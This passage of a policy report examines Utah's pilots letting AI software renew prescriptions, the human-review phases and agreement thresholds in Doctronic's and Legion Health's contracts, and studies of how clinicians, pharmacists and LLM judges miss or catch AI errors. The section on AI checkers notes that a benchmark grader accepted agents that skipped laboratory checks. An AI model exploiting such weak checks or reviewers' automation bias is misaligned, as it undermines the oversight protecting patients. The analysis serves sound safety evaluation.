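The Utah office used this precedent when it considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record. It argued that a strict requirement would hold AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a renewal do not meet. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment.

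The comparison is fair but limited, as the office recognized. A local pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember her, whereas the software exchanges text with a stranger. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals are for.

An emergency refill also differs in purpose from an autonomous renewal. It keeps the patient supplied until she can reach her doctor, which for the woman on lisinopril would mean one more bottle, whereas an autonomous renewal replaces the doctor's decision. The office relies on reviews of state law, which show that pharmacists may give emergency refills but not how often they make mistakes in doing so. If Utah wants to use emergency refills as a benchmark for AI, it should measure their error rate too.

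### When two people check the same dose

Children's hospitals have long required two nurses to check many drugs before giving them. The best evidence on whether this prevents errors comes from Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers in one children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

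Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases, or 1 percent. In 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by telling the second nurse the dose before that nurse had worked it out. The researchers call this a primed check.

Mandatory double-checking had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

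When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. A colleague may check more carefully when a nurse asks for help because something worries her. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway, and an observational study cannot rule that out.

Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether proper double-checking works. After an earlier review found too little evidence in favour of double-checks, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. This seems right, although a check that staff carry out properly 1 percent of the time gives little protection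 in practice.

Double-checks can miss errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that the double-check could still have caught, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error. Emergencies are an extreme test, but *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* also lists everyday obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check is unnecessary.

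### The pharmacist behind an AI renewal

Utah's software sends renewals to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist still has to dispense them. Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the first person to read each order. A pharmacist who doubts an order can contact the physician named on it, but that physician may know nothing about the patient.

The hospital studies probably overstate how many errors a pharmacist checking renewals would catch. Almost a third of the errors that Cabri and colleagues recorded involved a wrong dose, rate or frequency, and software that can only repeat an existing dose has fewer ways to make those errors. The remaining risk is that the patient's condition, other drugs or test results have changed. In the same data, 602 errors involved a conflict between the drug and a disease, another drug or a laboratory result. About 77 percent of those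 were potentially serious or life-threatening, compared with 49 percent of all the errors. A renewal check most needs to find these conflicts, although the proportions would differ because hospital patients are sicker than people renewing blood-pressure tablets.

They are also hard for a community pharmacist to find. Unlike a hospital pharmacist, who can usually open the patient's chart, she works from the dispensing history and whatever the patient tells her. Her alerts can detect drug interactions much more easily than failing kidneys, and a renewal at the same dose gives her little reason to ask questions.

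The pharmacist's check is therefore less independent of the software than it appears. The Utah office describes the Surescripts data available to Doctronic as a "fill record", and the pharmacist sees roughly the same information. She might still notice something the software missed, especially if she knows the patient. But if the patient's high potassium result is in clinic records that neither can open, she will probably approve the lisinopril, as the software did, because the result isn't in the data either of them has.

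## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

A doctor who can open the clinic's records might still approve the lisinopril renewal without noticing the high potassium. Her review is worthwhile only if she stops wrong orders without stopping many correct ones. Researchers have measured how often reviewers do each, though mostly with hospital drug doses, pill checks and diagnoses rather than renewals.

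### Doctors who receive wrong advice

An experiment in a mock intensive care unit in London closely resembled ordering real treatment. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to set doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous, with doses that were far too high or too low.

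The doctors then said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe ones. A nurse following a script then urged each doctor to reconsider one of the unsafe cases, and two junior doctors gave in.

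These conditions favoured the reviewers. They had about seven minutes per patient and no time pressure, and the errors were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the stopping rate. Eye-tracking of 19 doctors showed that they spent more time looking at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but not at the patient's chart or monitor. That would be a problem with lisinopril, because a dose of 10 milligrams looks normal on the screen and the evidence against it is in the chart.

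Reviewers are more likely to accept less obvious errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

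An earlier mammography experiment found a much larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, to build their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rates were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

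In all these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a company could tolerate in a product. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial closer to realistic conditions, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, while 477 changed from wrong to right. The pathologists therefore did not stop checking just because the software was usually correct. But they were making diagnoses from images, which is a more absorbing task than approving a prescription renewal.

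Showing doctors the software's sources is a common way to try to prevent misplaced trust, and the FDA's exemption for decision support depends partly on it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this approach with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many about diagnosis or treatment, and then saw answers with citations from CORA, a system that runs on the Llama 4 Scout model. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

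The citations helped doctors when CORA was right but hurt their accuracy when it was wrong. Doctors who had answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it.

According to the published counts, CORA alone would have been wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5 percent), while the doctors who reviewed its answers were wrong in 128 (17.4 percent). Exam questions may overstate the software's accuracy, since public questions can end up in a model's training data. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, CORA scored 62.2 percent with Llama 4 and 80.5 percent with the stronger GPT-5.

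### Pharmacists and pill-recognition software

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock dispensing task that 30 American pharmacists completed in early 2023. They compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images, 100 times alone and 100 times with help from an image-recognition program. The program is normally 98.5 percent accurate, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79 percent. Half the pharmacists saw only the program's judgment of whether the pills matched. The other half also saw a chart of its confidence.

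| Situation | Correct decisions without AI | With a simple verdict | With a verdict and confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, and the program rejects them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, but the program approves them | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, and the program approves them | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, but the program rejects them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

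A wrong pill that the program approves most resembles a wrong renewal. Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists against this error, but the evidence is weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases with AI help, so the percentages represent 25 of 30 errors caught with the chart and 23 of 30 without it.

Checks took about five to nine seconds on average. Pharmacists who saw the simple verdict were no faster than when they worked alone. The chart saved time, except when the program wrongly rejected the right pills.

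Another way to protect reviewers' judgement is to have them decide before they see the software's advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 study in which 50 pharmacists tried a version of the program that appeared only if it disagreed with their decision. When it wrongly challenged a correct decision, their trust in it fell more than when they had seen its advice from the start. These results concern trust rather than accuracy, but people who lose trust in a program because of false alarms may also ignore its correct warnings.

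### Approving a plan the software has drafted

Renewal software gives the doctor a finished decision to approve. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of a similar arrangement using g-AMIE, or guardrailed AMIE, a chatbot built on the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The chatbot interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message, which a primary care doctor later edits and approves.

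In 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, supervising doctors approved the chatbot's message, with or without edits, 93.3 percent of the time. Independent doctors rated the supervisor's decision favourably in only half of the scenarios. The supervisors' edits improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13, although supervisors reliably removed details that the chatbot had invented.

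Reviewing took doctors about 40 percent less time than full text consultations had in an earlier study. The supervisors still found it tiring, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes. The supervisors did even worse when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors had taken the history under the same rules, so some of the difficulty comes from judging a patient through someone else's notes. The researchers planted no errors, so the 93.3 percent approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes the supervisors would catch.

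By a rough estimate, clinicians at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics kept about 42 percent of the software's harmful recommendations out of their final notes in ordinary practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 and found harmful AI recommendations in 115, or 7.8 percent. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. The software also fully removed a risk from the clinicians' first notes in 118 encounters, so it may have prevented more harm than it added.

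Not every study finds that doctors copy the software. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. Those doctors also took histories and examined patients, so they had their own basis for a decision, whereas a doctor approving a renewal request usually has only the file.

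*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing rather than correct something on the page.

### Error rates without a reviewer

Omissions are also the most common serious mistake language models make in medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a drug or ordering a test, for benefit and harm. In the mid-2026 update, the researchers scored 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering.

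Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

One case concerned a cancer patient who had reacted severely to the drug nivolumab and wanted to keep taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro described another infusion as reasonable with precautions, while the newer GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. The tests ended in June 2026, so later models may do better.

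These rates include omitted tests, counselling and follow-up, so they are not prescribing error rates. The scoring also often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and the questions were hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist. Renewing lisinopril for a stable patient is easier, but the most likely serious mistake, failing to ask for a potassium test, is also an omission.

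Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors each handled six of the cases. Access to GPT-5.4 in April 2026 improved the doctors' plans, but they left out many appropriate actions the AI had suggested and scored below the leading models working alone. If they had added all the AI's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

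Older, smaller studies had broadly similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors followed guidelines 50.5 percent of the time on their own and 70 percent after reading AI recommendations. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in only 4 percent of scenarios.

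### A second AI system as the checker

If doctors miss omissions, another model might find them. Wu and colleagues had models revise each other's advice and found that reviewing a different model's work improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. The final reviewer had to be a strong model, because some combinations performed worse than the best model alone.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted mistakes into 416 runs of AI agents working with patient records and asked six open-weight models to judge them. When the models saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance.

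In 38 of the runs, the agent skipped a laboratory check, much as renewal software might skip the potassium test. The benchmark's grading program accepted all 38. Together, the AI judges and a rule-based checker that could read the full record detected 97 percent of the planted errors.

That result is encouraging for renewals. Applying a rule such as "do not renew lisinopril without a potassium result from the past year" requires only access to the record, not medical judgement. But rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated, and Ghafouri had chosen the errors in the test. Scores from AI judges alone are a weaker safeguard. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites research that found almost no agreement between models on absolute scores, so an answer that passes one judge's threshold could easily fail another's.

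AI can also check the clinician's decisions, so a person still decides first. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* compared pharmacists, software, and the two together on 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists using the software did best, but they were only 61 percent accurate. In a large primary care trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts considered 4.2 percent of 1,000 serious alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5 percent of the alerts fully and 57.3 percent partly, yet the trial found no clear change in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing.

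### The effect of review on 10,000 renewals

Suppose software renews 10,000 prescriptions, 2 percent (200) of them wrongly, and a person then reviews every one. The table applies the catch rates from three of the studies. These rates come from very different tasks, so they give a range rather than a forecast.

| Reviewers who perform like | Wrong renewals stopped | Wrong renewals that reach patients | Correct renewals stopped |
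|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the mock intensive care unit | 166 | 34 | 2,842 |
| Pharmacists with a simple verdict | 153 | 47 | 78 |
| Pharmacists with a confidence chart | 167 | 33 | 578 |
| Clinicians in Kenya | 83 | 117 | Unknown |

In the first row, only about one in 18 stopped renewals is wrong. Real reviewers would probably stop fewer correct renewals, because doctors disagree much less about repeating a blood-pressure tablet than about sepsis doses.

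Review time varies even more than accuracy. At seven minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take almost 1,200 hours. At the pharmacists' pace of seven seconds each, they would take about a day, but seven seconds is too short to read a patient's laboratory results.

Reviewing only a sample saves time but catches few of the software's mistakes. If doctors audit a random 10 percent of renewals after the software has sent them, they will see about 20 of the 200 wrong ones and recognise perhaps 17 as wrong. The other 183 will go unnoticed unless a pharmacist or patient spots them.

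Adding an AI checker could help a lot or hardly at all. A checker that catches 97 percent of wrong renewals would leave six of the 200. If a doctor then caught 83 percent of those, about one would reach a patient. But if she tends to miss the same cases as the checker, all six could reach patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this overlap determines whether a second reader makes patients safer, and proposes that health systems audit it.

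These results can support the view that human review adds little. Doctors made CORA's answers less accurate overall, supervisors' edits harmed g-AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved them, and doctors using GPT-5.4 scored below leading models alone. If software errs in 2 percent of cases and its reviewers err more often, many of the reviewers' corrections will be mistakes. A company could then argue that doctors should spend their time on difficult cases instead.

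The same results can also mean that review needs a better design. Reviewers did worst when they saw a persuasive answer before forming their own, and when the software omitted something, they had nothing on the screen to question. In a better process, fixed rules would block any renewal that lacks a required test, and the doctor would see the potassium result before the software's decision.

The case for redesign is stronger for renewals. In the exam questions and written cases where AI outperformed doctors, both had essentially the same facts. A doctor reviewing a renewal can call the patient, open another clinic's records or order a blood test, and learn something the software could not have known. She loses that advantage if her job is only to approve what is on the screen, and in that case the sceptics are probably right about her.

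The agreement rates that Utah collects cannot establish whether doctors catch the software's mistakes, because a mistake that the doctor and the software share counts as agreement. A company could find out more by adding fictitious prescription renewals with known errors to the doctors' queue and counting how many they stop.

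## How Utah lets AI renew and write prescriptions

Doctronic reports its agreement rates to Utah every month under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state suspends enforcement of named rules for one AI product for a limited time. By October 2026, Utah had approved prescription pilots by four companies. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI may renew existing prescriptions, while Nolla Health may start patients on acne treatments.

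### Who has to consent

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce to run what it called a learning laboratory for AI. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, allows the office to let a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use".

It can do so only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also agrees. For medical products, this is usually the director of the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL). The state's Medical Licensing Board only advises DOPL. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked officials to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The officials refused in a letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

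A company must show that it has a plan for monitoring the risks and the expertise and money to run the test. The possible benefits to consumers must be large enough that they may outweigh those risks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants also submit their insurance policy and, if the product uses generative AI, the cases they used for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it produce unwanted output).

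The office must audit each company regularly and can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, allows two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a pilot can now run for up to three years.

The 2026 amendments, which came after Doctronic had signed its agreement, also explicitly allow the state to permit the use of AI despite a law that would otherwise prevent it. The 2024 law defined regulatory mitigation mainly as softer penalties, such as lower fines or time to fix a violation, along with "other terms" suited to the technology. It also referred to requirements that an agreement "expressly waived or modified", so the office could probably already grant such permission, but on a less clear legal basis.

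### The waivers for Doctronic and its doctors

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a signed contract, despite the word "draft" in its title. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, and the heads of the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calling Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills".

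The first waiver protects Doctronic because DOPL will not treat its AI as practising without a licence when the AI authorises a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. The contract also adapts the state's telehealth rules. If the AI follows the agreed procedure, DOPL treats it as having met the duty to document a patient's history and symptoms. The contract lifts a restriction on treating telehealth patients based only on a history they supply themselves, and exempts the AI from having to give patients a medical record of the encounter.

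A second waiver protects the clinician named as the prescriber on the renewal. DOPL will not pursue her for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if she relies on the AI and has no other role. She loses this protection if she interacts directly with a patient or another health care provider.

This condition is meant to hold doctors who take part in someone's care to the usual standards, which is sensible. Read literally, though, it could discourage a doctor from helping. If a pharmacist calls with a question about a renewal and she answers, she has interacted with another provider. The contract requires Doctronic to have doctors available for such calls, so the company could avoid the problem by having different doctors sign renewals and answer the phone, but the pharmacist would then be talking to someone who did not sign the order.

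Under the second waiver, DOPL has agreed not to enforce some licensing standards against a doctor whose only role is to let her name be used. The standards remain in the law, but the waiver complicates the Utah Office of AI Policy's assurance to patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that the licensing standards for them "are untouched".

The contract waives only the laws it names, so privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even after removing their names. An injured patient can still sue. The waivers do not cover the company's other services, such as its general health chatbot and its $39 video visits with doctors.

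Utah could waive only its own laws, so federal law still applies, and the contract makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permit it needs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law lets AI programs handle prescriptions.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose the woman on lisinopril lives in Utah and has nearly finished her last authorised bottle. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website. Before the chatbot discusses her request, it must tell her that it is generative AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. An outside company then verifies her identity, partly to stop her from using several accounts to collect extra supplies.

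Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers. If either step fails, the software gives her a technical support address and ends the process. A patient with a smudged label may need to find a doctor elsewhere before her tablets run out.

If the photograph passes, Doctronic looks up her most recent prescription on the Surescripts network, which catches some outdated bottles. If her doctor has since raised the dose to 20 milligrams, her case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah because the doses don't match. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a prescription can still look active in dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug.

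The chatbot then asks what she takes lisinopril for, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, symptoms, other medicines and supplements, and recent changes in her health. For lisinopril, the most important subject on the list is "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests". She could truthfully say she had a blood test last month and not know that it showed high potassium.

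David Nau, a professor of pharmacy, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a patient renewing lisinopril also might not know her blood pressure. He notes that Doctronic's system cannot measure it, but a pharmacist can.

If the software finds that the renewal fits clinical guidelines, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply at the same dose. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician has to approve the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy the woman has chosen. It arrives labelled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer the case to a Doctronic physician instead of relying on the software's decision.

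The woman's own doctor might never find out about the renewal. Nau told Drug Topics that primary care doctors would not know about a renewal unless they looked for it. He also doubts that the service will reach many of its intended patients, because people often learn they have no refills left only at the pharmacy, which then contacts their usual doctor.

Doctronic's 90-day limit is a safeguard compared with the 360 days the woman's doctor prescribed, since patients have to answer the software's questions at least four times a year. The contract also limits how many times patients can renew before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth, but it leaves the number to the "accepted standard of care" for each drug.

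### When the software must hand over a case

Patients can request a human physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back. The software must also escalate a case on its own if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication from the medicine, or if the case is too complex. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but gives no values.

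Conflicting information is the easiest of these triggers to test, because an examiner can submit a bottle and a pharmacy record that don't match. Complexity is harder to test, because an outsider could find out whether a 58-year-old on five medicines counts as complex only by submitting such a case.

Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation for mistakes. The review could catch a chatbot that invents a fact or ignores an answer, but it is unlikely to help with the potassium result, because the reviewing model has access only to the same conversation.

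### Which drugs are on the list

The formulary in the signed contract has 192 entries, including vitamin E, melatonin, the blood pressure drug lisinopril and the blood thinner apixaban. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and the state had Doctronic remove several drugs that the reviewers considered riskier than the rest.

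The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. That should leave 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191, which may have been correct between the two removals.

The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The office says the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but this is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and five statins. In a May 2026 memo, the office explains that kidney tests matter for metformin and some blood-pressure drugs, and liver tests for statins.

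The office relied on this distinction when it decided not to require Doctronic to obtain full health records. It argued that the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a record would matter most. It also worried about access, because by one estimate 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them would have no record to retrieve. It recommended a voluntary approach in which Doctronic would ask patients why they declined to share records or book a telehealth visit.

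For a few drugs, the same memo proposes stricter rules.

| Drugs | What the office proposed |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every renewal, with any "yes" going to a physician. A first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and twice-yearly reviews, with current laboratory results on file |
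| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | A basic metabolic panel on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90 |

A basic metabolic panel is a blood test that includes the potassium and kidney function measurements the woman on lisinopril needs. In the memo, the office proposes the test for chlorthalidone but not for lisinopril. It also doesn't mention spironolactone, another drug on the list that can raise potassium. These gaps may exist because the office was responding to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. Reviewing every drug on the list to see which ones need a recent test would have been more reliable.

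### 250 patients or 250 per drug group?

Doctronic's contract reduces physicians' review in three phases. In phase one, physicians approve every renewal before it goes out. In phase two, the software issues renewals without prior approval for the first time, and physicians review every one afterwards. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

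The contract applies phase one to "the first 250 patients" and phase two to the next 1,000. Later accounts differ because the state changed the rule. The Utah Office of AI Policy explains that the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, whereas now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The second version is the current one. (The office counts prescriptions where the contract counts patients, a difference that matters because one patient may renew several drugs.)

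The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the state uses these groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before every class can move to phase two. The change also makes the evidence more useful. If one request in 50 was for a blood thinner, the original 250 would have included about five, far too few to show whether the software handles blood thinners safely. But less common drugs could take months longer than blood-pressure drugs to reach phase two, and a patient who takes both might have a physician check one renewal in advance but not the other.

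The office must approve a group's move forward, even after the group reaches 250. The standard Doctronic has to meet is less clear. The contract lists measures for phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board only that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety".

Some of the measures are also odd choices. One is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, although a more careful system might approve fewer. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must report any harm it learns about, but none of the listed measures tracks whether patients' treatment kept working.

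According to Tanner, Doctronic was still in phase one in early November, after its first 12 months had ended, so the state had presumably granted an extension.

### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Legion Health, a virtual clinic, signed its agreement in mid-March 2026. The state wanted to relieve a shortage of mental health care, which it says leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Legion's software may renew prescriptions only for psychiatric drugs that a patient already takes, mostly for depression and anxiety.

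TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists the main drugs Legion may renew, including sertraline, fluoxetine and bupropion. Legion's exclusions are more specific than Doctronic's. It may not renew benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate or any drug that needs new blood work or a heart tracing before the patient can safely continue it.

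Legion's software must hand over a patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania, becomes pregnant, gets worse or has severe side effects. These triggers address one of the main objections to automating psychiatric renewals. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist, told Drug Topics that patients may need their medicines adjusted after a sudden event, and that a bot was unlikely to manage this. The software has to recognise when a patient needs an adjustment, but it does not have to make it.

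Urgent cases may reach a clinician too slowly. TechRepublic reports that they should enter a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that could be three working days, and a patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday might wait until Wednesday. According to the state's own summary, the software escalates such cases immediately, but this may describe when the software stops rather than when a person responds.

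Of the 13 Legion drugs that TechRepublic names, all but trazodone and mirtazapine are also on Doctronic's list. A Utah resident who takes sertraline could choose between Legion, which has detailed psychiatric safeguards, and Doctronic, whose contract has only general ones. The state presumably learned from the first agreement when it wrote the second, and applying Legion's triggers to both services would make sense.

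Legion has been slow to start. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early December that the company still planned to launch its pilot before the end of the year. If the pilot's 12 months began when Legion signed, about three-quarters of that time has passed.

### What 98 percent agreement proves

Legion's agreement sets pass marks, which Doctronic's does not. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a clinician reviews Legion's first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the software must match the clinician's judgement more than 98 percent of the time. Clinicians review the next 1,000 requests after any prescriptions have been sent, and the match rate must exceed 99 percent before Legion can move to monthly sampling.

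Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250, because five would be exactly 98 percent agreement, which is not enough. In the second test, it can have at most nine in 1,000.

Luck plays a part in results like these. Software that clinicians would disagree with 3 percent of the time over the long run should produce seven or eight disagreements in 250 cases, but it will sometimes produce four. If every case has the same independent chance *d* of a disagreement, the probability of passing the first test is

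P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) · *d*^k · (1 − *d*)^(250 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4.

The second test works the same way, with 1,000 cases and k from 0 to 9.

| True agreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 97% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

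The first test reliably stops poor software but is less good at separating adequate software from excellent software. Software with 97 percent agreement passes about one time in eight, and software with 99 percent agreement fails about one time in nine. Passing with exactly four disagreements shows only that the software's true agreement rate is probably between 96 and 99.6 percent.

The second test is much stricter because it has more cases and a higher threshold. Software with 97 percent agreement that had passed the first test by luck would almost certainly fail the second. But during the second test, the software would be sending orders before anyone had read them. It would fail at its tenth disagreement, after about 330 renewals, and patients might already have the tablets from all ten.

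Allowing repeated attempts would weaken the first test. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. If the company could try again with another 250 cases each time, software with 97 percent agreement would have about an even chance of passing within five attempts.

These calculations measure agreement with clinicians, and software that never refuses anyone can still have a high agreement rate. Suppose clinicians would turn down four of the first 250 requests. Software that approved all 250 would disagree with them four times and pass. The test is informative only if enough patients should be refused, but most people who ask to renew an antidepressant that suits them are straightforward cases.

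Separate rates for approvals and refusals would partly solve this. Doctronic has to report both to the state. The most useful figure for either company would be what share of the patients who should have been refused actually were, but four such patients in 250 are too few to estimate it reliably. The fictitious requests with known errors described earlier would provide more cases that should be refused.

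Reviewers affect the result too. A clinician who approved everything without reading it would give a perfect score to software that did the same. A very careful clinician might cause good software to fail by noticing things that most of her colleagues would let pass. If two clinicians would agree on only 97 percent of renewals, a 99 percent threshold would measure how closely the software imitates one of them.

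Rare errors are the hardest to find. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 500 renewals, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 250 contain no such mistake, and an 8 percent chance that all 1,250 reviewed cases contain none.

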